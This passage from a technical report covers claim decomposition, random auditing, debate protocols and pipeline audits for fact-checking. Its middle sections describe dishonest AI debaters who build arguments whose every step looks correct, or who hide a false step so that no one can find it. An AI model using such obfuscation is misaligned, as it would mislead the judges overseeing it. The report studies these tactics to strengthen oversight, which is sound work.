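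Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose a method that they say avoids those counterexamples. Its calculations depend on how the sub-claims are related. When nobody knows how far the sub-claims depend on each other, the Fréchet bounds give the possible range, such as 0.05 to 0.30 for the four bus-fare leaves. Avoiding known counterexamples doesn't show that the numbers match how often real systems fail, and Bloomfield and Rushby still rely mainly on logical soundness and a thorough search for objections.

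Practitioners are also doubtful about numerical confidence estimates. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to an advanced AI system, cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named such estimates as a way of gaining confidence. According to the paper, the numbers are likely to be more useful for comparing cases than as absolute probabilities.

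### What a random sample can find

A reviewer who can't check every step could check some at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is wrong. A random sample of 20 includes the wrong step only 2% of the time. For N steps, of which m are wrong, and a sample of n,

chance of finding a wrong step = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample.

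| Wrong steps in 1,000 | Chance that a sample of 20 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 950 |
| 10 | 18% | 258 |
| 50 | 65% | 57 |

Sampling can estimate an error rate, but it can't show that there are no errors. If all 20 sampled steps are correct, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of the steps are wrong. That may be enough for a score like FActScore, which averages over many facts, but not for an argument that a single error would invalidate, and errors compound quickly over many splits. An argument that would still hold with up to 50 errors is much easier to check, because finding 57 sampled steps correct would be good evidence that it holds.

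The sample also has to include splits, because a reviewer who checks every leaf can still miss a "because" that was dropped when a claim was split. In a tree that splits every claim in two, 1,024 leaves require 1,023 splits. Following one random path from the top claim to a leaf covers ten of those splits, but 20 such paths have only a 4% chance of including any given split in the lowest row. A better plan is to check all 31 splits in the top five rows, each of which affects a large part of the argument, and sample the rest.

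Being able to tell at each split which half contains the error would help far more than checking a larger sample. Ten such decisions would locate one bad leaf among 1,024.

### Splitting questions so that people can judge them

Several proposals for supervising AI depend on splitting a hard question into pieces that a person can judge. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes describes one, iterated distillation and amplification. A model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. A second model learns to imitate that person solving a larger problem with the first model's help, and each repetition adds a level to the tree of subproblems.

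In debate, another such proposal, two AI systems defend competing answers and pursue one disputed sub-claim at a time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value, the author traces the calculation, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library the production system uses. A person can check the version without reading the rest of the code. Unlike random sampling, debate has a critic to guide which part is checked.

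*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate with people in all the roles. Dishonest debaters soon made arguments in which every claim was correct but the whole was misleading, which is the central problem of this report. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round: given these sub-questions and their answers, which answer to the main question is better? An honest debater could then dispute the step from the sub-answers to the main answer instead of attacking a true sub-claim. The added question works like a side-claim, except that an opponent decides when it needs examining.

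### The obfuscated-arguments problem

Barnes and Christiano could not fix another problem. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can find the faulty step. A short piece of logic shows how. Let F be a false statement, and let A be a statement that, as far as either debater knows, is equally likely to be true or false. The dishonest debater claims:

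1. A
2. If A, then F.

The two claims, "A" and "if A, then F", entail F, so the split is sufficient. Because F is false, exactly one of the claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, only the first claim is false, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The debater then splits each claim in a similar way. Using another uncertain statement B, the debater splits the first claim into "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A".

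Each round doubles the number of claims, and exactly one is still false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves. The honest opponent knows that one leaf is false but can only say that each has about a 0.1% chance of being false. Every split would pass a perfect sufficiency test, and a person who checks 20 random leaves will miss the false one 98% of the time.

For example, a fast test can show that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors, but no known method can factor a well-chosen large number in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide the range of possible factors into intervals, and claim for each interval that it contains no factor. The opponent would have to factor the number to identify which interval's claim is false.

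Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on a search known to be hard. They worried more about their physics questions, such as those about icebergs and a ball on a string. They believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied, and saw no easy way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones.

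Honest arguments were also long, and a single error could ruin them. Two honest trees had about 30 nodes each with less than half of each tree written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about a leaf was between 96% and nearly 100%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to decide for the honest side, and few people can judge a physics claim that precisely.

The evidence comes from a small group of people and one subject, physics, though the logical construction doesn't depend on physics. Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would be enough, either because the argument is small or because it would take many errors to make it wrong.

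One reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance, so that each could quote any unsupported passage in the other's. This works only for arguments short enough to write out in full.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the opponent's task from finding the faulty sub-claim to estimating how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The debate has two AI players, a prover and this opponent, called the estimator.

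1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and proposes sub-claims that would settle the matter.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A program draws one combination at random from those probabilities and works out whether it makes the claim true.
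5. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim.

In each round, the prover's reward is

w × s × (v − p).

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and v is 1 if the program (or, in the last round, the person) finds the claim true and 0 if not. The sign s is +1 if the prover's output was "too low", −1 if it was "too high" and 0 if it was "about right". The weight w grows from round to round. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

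Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten necessary sub-claims, and nobody knows which one is false. The estimator treats exactly one as false, with each equally likely to be the one, so it assigns each sub-claim a 0.9 probability of being true and the whole claim a probability of 0. The prover picks a sub-claim and challenges 0.9 as too low. If a person judges that sub-claim, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The prover therefore gains nothing on average from an obfuscated argument unless it can locate the flaw better than the estimator can.

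The same probabilities can put an honest prover at a disadvantage. If the claim and all ten sub-claims are true, the estimator is wrong by 1 about the claim but by only 0.1 about each sub-claim, so the person's verdict penalizes the estimator only slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this with a condition called stability. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the parent claim is wrong with probability at most ρε.

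If a claim has ten true sub-claims and all are necessary, ρ is 10. If the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4 however many studies there are, because a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. The weight w grows by a factor of ρ each round, so an estimator who hides a large error among many small ones is still penalised for it.

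### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts, for debates with d levels of splitting.

- Suppose the prover can correctly answer every question in its argument and every split is ρ-stable. An honest prover then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator with limited extra computing power that holds the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions that it answers correctly.

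A prover therefore does best by answering correctly. The second part holds even if the splits are unstable and the sub-claims are too hard for anyone to answer, so the protocol rejects some good arguments to avoid rewarding bad ones.

These results are all mathematical and rest on demanding assumptions. A further theorem shows that training which reaches the game's equilibrium produces a prover that is right on more than 95% of questions. With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, the theorem requires the prover's argument to be unstable on at most about one question in 25,600, and the same limit applies to arguments containing a question the prover can't answer. The proof's limit on the estimator's computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims per split, which is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but nobody could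 run its procedure for constructing one, because each step needs the true answers.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so winning one debate doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. The protocol is therefore suited to training AI systems, but a pipeline couldn't use it as it stands to check a particular claim.

In the theory, a fixed program computes the answer to each claim from the answers to its sub-claims. The theorem takes this rule for combining answers as given, but for ordinary sentences the hard part is often deciding whether the sub-claims settle the parent claim. In the bus fare example, the protocol would need a program that does not treat the fare cut and the rise in ridership as enough to establish the parent claim.

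The protocol is a poor fit for mathematical proofs because one false lemma can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. An earlier version of their paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the correction.

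### Criticism and a first experiment

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum. In a comment there, Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions. She wanted more experiments. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists another open problem: a prover could steer the debate towards leaves that people systematically misjudge.

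*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an assurance case for an AI system trained through debate. It relies on the new protocol to meet one of its requirements, avoiding obfuscated arguments. The strength of the case is therefore limited by how realistic the theorem's assumptions are.

Guan and Hou (2026) describe their experiment in *When Debate Fails* as the first full test with language models. They trained provers and estimators on questions about long passages, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and used larger commercial models in place of the human judge. The training didn't work. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's average reward was slightly negative and its behavior hardly changed from its starting point. The two larger Llama models did no better.

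Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way language models learn, rather than to scale. But they also list small models and shallow trees among the likely causes, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. They didn't test obfuscated arguments and don't regard the result as refuting the theory.

Their sample transcript shows a more basic fault. The first sub-claim didn't represent the main claim, and the next wasn't directly connected to the first. Even if the estimator judged such sub-claims well, its verdicts would reveal little about the answer. Guan and Hou propose measuring how well each sub-claim fits its parent, for instance with an entailment model, and discarding poor splits before training.

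## Measuring how often decomposition fails in a pipeline

Published error rates depend on the texts, models and prompts tested, so they may not hold for a new pipeline. To measure its failures directly, a builder needs a few hundred claims, some human raters and a way to rerun the pipeline from any stage.

### An audit in five steps

1. Draw a random sample of splits, and have people rate their sufficiency and faithfulness without seeing the leaf verdicts.
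2. Correct the faulty splits and rerun the rest of the pipeline.
3. Replace the verifier's verdicts with true labels for the leaves, and count the wrong verdicts that remain.
4. Plant splits that have true leaves and a false parent, and count how many the pipeline catches.
5. Report errors of splitting, judging and combining separately.

For the first step, two people should rate each split independently. A split is insufficient if every sub-claim could be true and the original false, and unfaithful if the original could be true and some sub-claim false. Raters who find either fault should write down the case they have in mind, such as a city where petrol prices caused the rise in ridership. An overall impression is less reliable, since *Averaging Bias* warns that a label on a whole sentence may hide an error in one part. The raters shouldn't see the leaf verdicts, because a row of passes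 makes any split look good.

The second and third steps need a correct verdict for each parent claim. People have to establish it from the evidence, without using the split. Akhter and colleagues supplied true leaf labels in this way, but then used a language model to combine them. An auditor should use the pipeline's own combination rule instead. Suppose a pipeline gets 40 of 200 claims wrong, and the auditor reruns it with corrected splits, with true leaf labels, and with both. The table shows invented counts of wrong verdicts.

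| | Pipeline's leaf verdicts | True leaf labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original splits | 40 | 22 |
| Corrected splits | 32 | 6 |

If no correction creates a new error, these counts sort the 40 errors by cause. Correcting the split alone fixes 8, correcting the leaf verdicts alone fixes 18, and 8 more need both corrections. The last 6 remain after both corrections, so either the combination rule is at fault or the reference verdict is wrong. Reference verdicts can be wrong when annotation is ambiguous, which Magomere and colleagues list among the causes of error in their own system, along with poor splits, insufficient evidence and faulty reasoning by the verifier.

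The auditor should compare the runs claim by claim, because two faults can cancel out. If a split drops the false part of a claim, the remaining parts are all true, but the verifier may wrongly reject one of them. The pipeline then correctly rejects the claim, but for the wrong reason, so neither fault shows up in the totals.

### Planting errors

Lost links are rare in a random sample, so it's easier to construct examples than to collect them. If one split in 50 loses a link, an auditor would have to read about 5,000 splits to find 100 examples. One way to construct them is to take a sentence about an event with a well-documented cause and replace the cause with another event that really happened. If petrol prices caused a rise in ridership, and the city also repainted its buses that year, "ridership rose because the city repainted its buses" is false although both clauses are true. MontageLie's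 reordered stories can supply cases where the order of events is wrong.

Each planted sentence allows two tests. The first gives the two-clause split directly to the component that checks splits and measures whether it detects the missing link. The second runs the false sentence through the whole pipeline and measures whether the decomposer drops the link and, if so, whether any later stage detects the error.

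The test set also needs true sentences with complete splits, because a checker that rejects everything would catch every planted error. If the checker catches 90 of 100 planted errors, its true detection rate is probably between about 83% and 94%. Multiplying the share it misses by the frequency of lost links in the random sample gives a rough estimate of how often they get through in practice. That estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones.

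### VetScore as a worked case

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, carried out part of such an audit. Their pipeline, VetScore, checks answers to veterinary questions against the excerpts that the answers cite. It splits each passage, usually about a sentence, into claims and decides whether the excerpts support each one. It also rates from 1 to 5 how much harm could follow if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. The score of a passage is

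Σ wᵢ^2.426 vᵢ / Σ wᵢ^2.426,

where wᵢ is the harm rating of claim i, and vᵢ is 1 if the excerpts support the claim and 0 if not. With this exponent, claims rated 5 carry half the total weight when all five ratings are equally common.

Kartáč and colleagues read 120 randomly chosen passages with their splits and found faults in 11.

| Fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of meaning | 5 | The text links early death to old age combined with a brain lesion, but one sub-claim links it to old age alone |
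| Incomplete split | 3 | One sub-claim gives both a dose and how often to repeat it |
| Unresolved reference | 2 | A sub-claim mentions "the same cohort" without identifying it |
| Uninformative claim | 1 | A sub-claim states only that some evidence is the most current |

They report no omissions, but two of the five shifts of meaning are lost links between statements. In one passage, the drug ponazuril is a credible option because of two properties, but the split lists the option and the properties without the "because". In the other, the recovery of dogs that received no antimicrobials is evidence that supportive care is usually enough, but the split doesn't present it as evidence. Both splits are insufficient, whereas the incomplete splits needn't break either condition.

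Eleven faults in 120 is 9%, but with a sample this size the true rate could plausibly be about 5% to 16%. Even if there had been no omissions in the sample, the true omission rate could be as high as about 2.5%. Counting the two lost links as omissions gives an estimate of 1.7%, with a range of roughly 0.5% to 6%. These ranges account only for sampling error, not for faults that the readers overlooked, and the paper gives no measure of agreement between readers for this step.

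Kartáč and colleagues then corrected all 11 splits by hand and reran the later stages. The scores changed by 0.07 on average, ignoring direction, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.12. Averaged over all 120 passages, the change was 0.006. Five scores fell, two rose and four stayed the same.

The average hides one large change, in a passage whose score fell from 1.000 to 0.733. It was one of four passages, out of 11, that had a perfect score before the correction. Under a rule that requires every sub-claim to pass, the pipeline would have accepted this passage before the correction and rejected it afterwards, with no change to its verdicts on the other ten. The figure of 0.006 helps someone compare the average quality of several chatbots, but a vet who relies on a single passage needs to know how often a verdict changes.

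An auditor who repeats this test should also rerun the original splits several times. The judging models in the paper's main experiments ran with a setting that allows random variation, so rerunning them could by itself change the score slightly.

The paper's main evaluation can't reveal faulty splits. Its 18 veterinary experts rated the individual claims the decomposer produced, and Kartáč and colleagues combined those ratings into a human score for each passage. Any fault in the split therefore affects both the human score and the pipeline's score. The best model's verdicts on claims correlated at 0.78 with the experts' ratings, but this measures only how well it judged individual claims. The same design puts a model that scores whole passages at a disadvantage, because the human scores come from the splits. Nobody rated whole passages because Kartáč and colleagues considered the task too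 complex, so the third step of the audit isn't possible with their data.

### Why the effect was small

Other experiments found much larger effects. When Tran and colleagues replaced FActScore's splits with their own, fact-checking accuracy rose by 1 to 22 percentage points across five datasets. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) tested a rigid template that divides every claim into who, what, when, where, why and how. On FEVER, a set of short claims about Wikipedia, the template cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%.

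These experiments changed every split, whereas Kartáč and colleagues corrected only the faulty ones. The template, not splitting itself, caused the loss on FEVER, since the same model reached 93.3% with ordinary atomic claims. A poor choice of decomposer can therefore hurt a pipeline far more than the occasional mistakes of a reasonable one.

VetScore's scoring also softens the effect of a fault because it averages over about four claims per passage. Restoring one missing, unsupported claim might lower a perfect score only to about 0.8, whereas it would flip a yes-or-no verdict. The pipeline also receives the cited excerpts in its prompt. If it had to search for them, a phrase like "the same cohort" could make it retrieve the wrong study.

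VetScore's splits don't seem unusually good. About 9% had faults, close to the 8.6% that Kamoi and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, although the two studies counted different kinds of fault. The mild result is therefore probably due more to the task and the scoring than to a better decomposer, but no experiment has separated these causes. Effects should be larger in a pipeline that searches the web for evidence on political claims and gives yes-or-no verdicts.

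### When one model splits, judges and audits

People checked VetScore's splits, but many builders would give that job to a language model, often the one that wrote the splits. If the model overlooks the same links when splitting and when checking, the audit will find few errors where the pipeline makes them.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of shared error in a different task. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. To separate self-agreement from general leniency, every model also judged the wrong answers of all six, without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for each judge's leniency and the plausibility of each model's errors, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5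 times higher when the judge had written it.

Even when the models answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases. A narrower test did better. The program found a visible detail that would distinguish the answer from a rival one, asked the model about that detail alone, and based the verdict on the model's reply. This overturned 24% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12% of the correct ones.

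In a comparable test for a split, a model would describe a situation in which every sub-claim is true and the original claim is false. In a separate run, a model that isn't shown the split or told its purpose would then judge whether the situation is possible. Jin and colleagues' percentages don't apply to splits, and their experiment doesn't show that this test would work.

Using a model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or base architecture, and also when they were more accurate. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that pick the better of two answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. In up to 28% of its comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another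 only because the test treated each judge's vote as independent evidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judging model.

None of these studies measures how often a decomposer and an auditor share errors on splits. A builder can measure this with faulty splits that people found or planted. If two auditing models each miss 30% of these splits and their errors are independent, about 9% should get past both. If 25% get past both, the second model catches few of the faulty splits that the first one misses. The set should include faulty splits from several decomposers, so that the builder can see whether a model is more likely to pass the ones it produced itself.

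### Leaderboards and guarantees for the whole pipeline

Published rankings rarely help a builder choose a pipeline whose verdicts follow from their evidence. In their September 2026 survey of formal methods, Kekatos and colleagues point to the leaderboard of OpenFactCheck, a framework for building and comparing fact-checkers, which reports accuracy, latency and cost. A checker whose verdicts follow from its stated evidence can rank the same as one whose verdicts merely tend to be correct. The standard test sets have the same limitation because they don't include reference derivations. Kekatos and colleagues suggest adding a score for valid derivations to OpenFactCheck instead of building a new benchmark.

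Dey and Collomosse offer a simpler measure, the share of "supported" verdicts whose cited text entails the claim according to an entailment model. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.4% accuracy when it judged whole claims directly, but only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts passed this test. The true share is probably higher, because on two other datasets, where people had marked the evidence, the test confirmed only 59% of the verdicts from direct prompting that should have passed. A checker can also raise its score by rarely answering "supported", so Dey and Collomosse report accuracy alongside it.

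They also look for verdicts whose cited documents each support a different part of the claim but don't describe the same event. The same kind of joint condition is missing in the merged biographies that Chiang and Lee studied.

Testing each component well does not guarantee that the whole pipeline works, and Kekatos and colleagues found no framework that derives a guarantee for the pipeline from guarantees on its components. As a first step, they propose contracts that specify what each component assumes about its input and guarantees about its output. In a pipeline that splits claims, the combination rule would assume that the split is sufficient, and an earlier component would have to guarantee it.

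An audit can provide a weaker, statistical substitute. If every wrong verdict involves at least one fault in splitting, judging or combining, the share of wrong verdicts can't exceed the sum of the three fault rates, however the faults are related. For example, if these faults occur in 3%, 4% and 1% of parent claims, at most 8% of verdicts are wrong. The rates must be measured per parent claim, not per leaf, and the limit holds only for claims like those in the audit. Sampling error also makes each rate uncertain.

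### What a published verdict should record

The International Fact-Checking Network's code requires its members to give their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. For a pipeline that splits claims, a reader would need:

- the claim as checked, including the population, period, measure and edition of the data
- every sub-claim, including those that state relations, and the combination rule
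- a verdict of supported, refuted or unsupported for each leaf, with the passage that settled it
- any part of the claim that the pipeline left unchecked
- the result of the sufficiency and faithfulness checks, and who or what carried them out
- the models that split the claim and judged the leaves
- the error rates from the latest audit on similar claims, with their ranges
- the date of the verdict and any later corrections.
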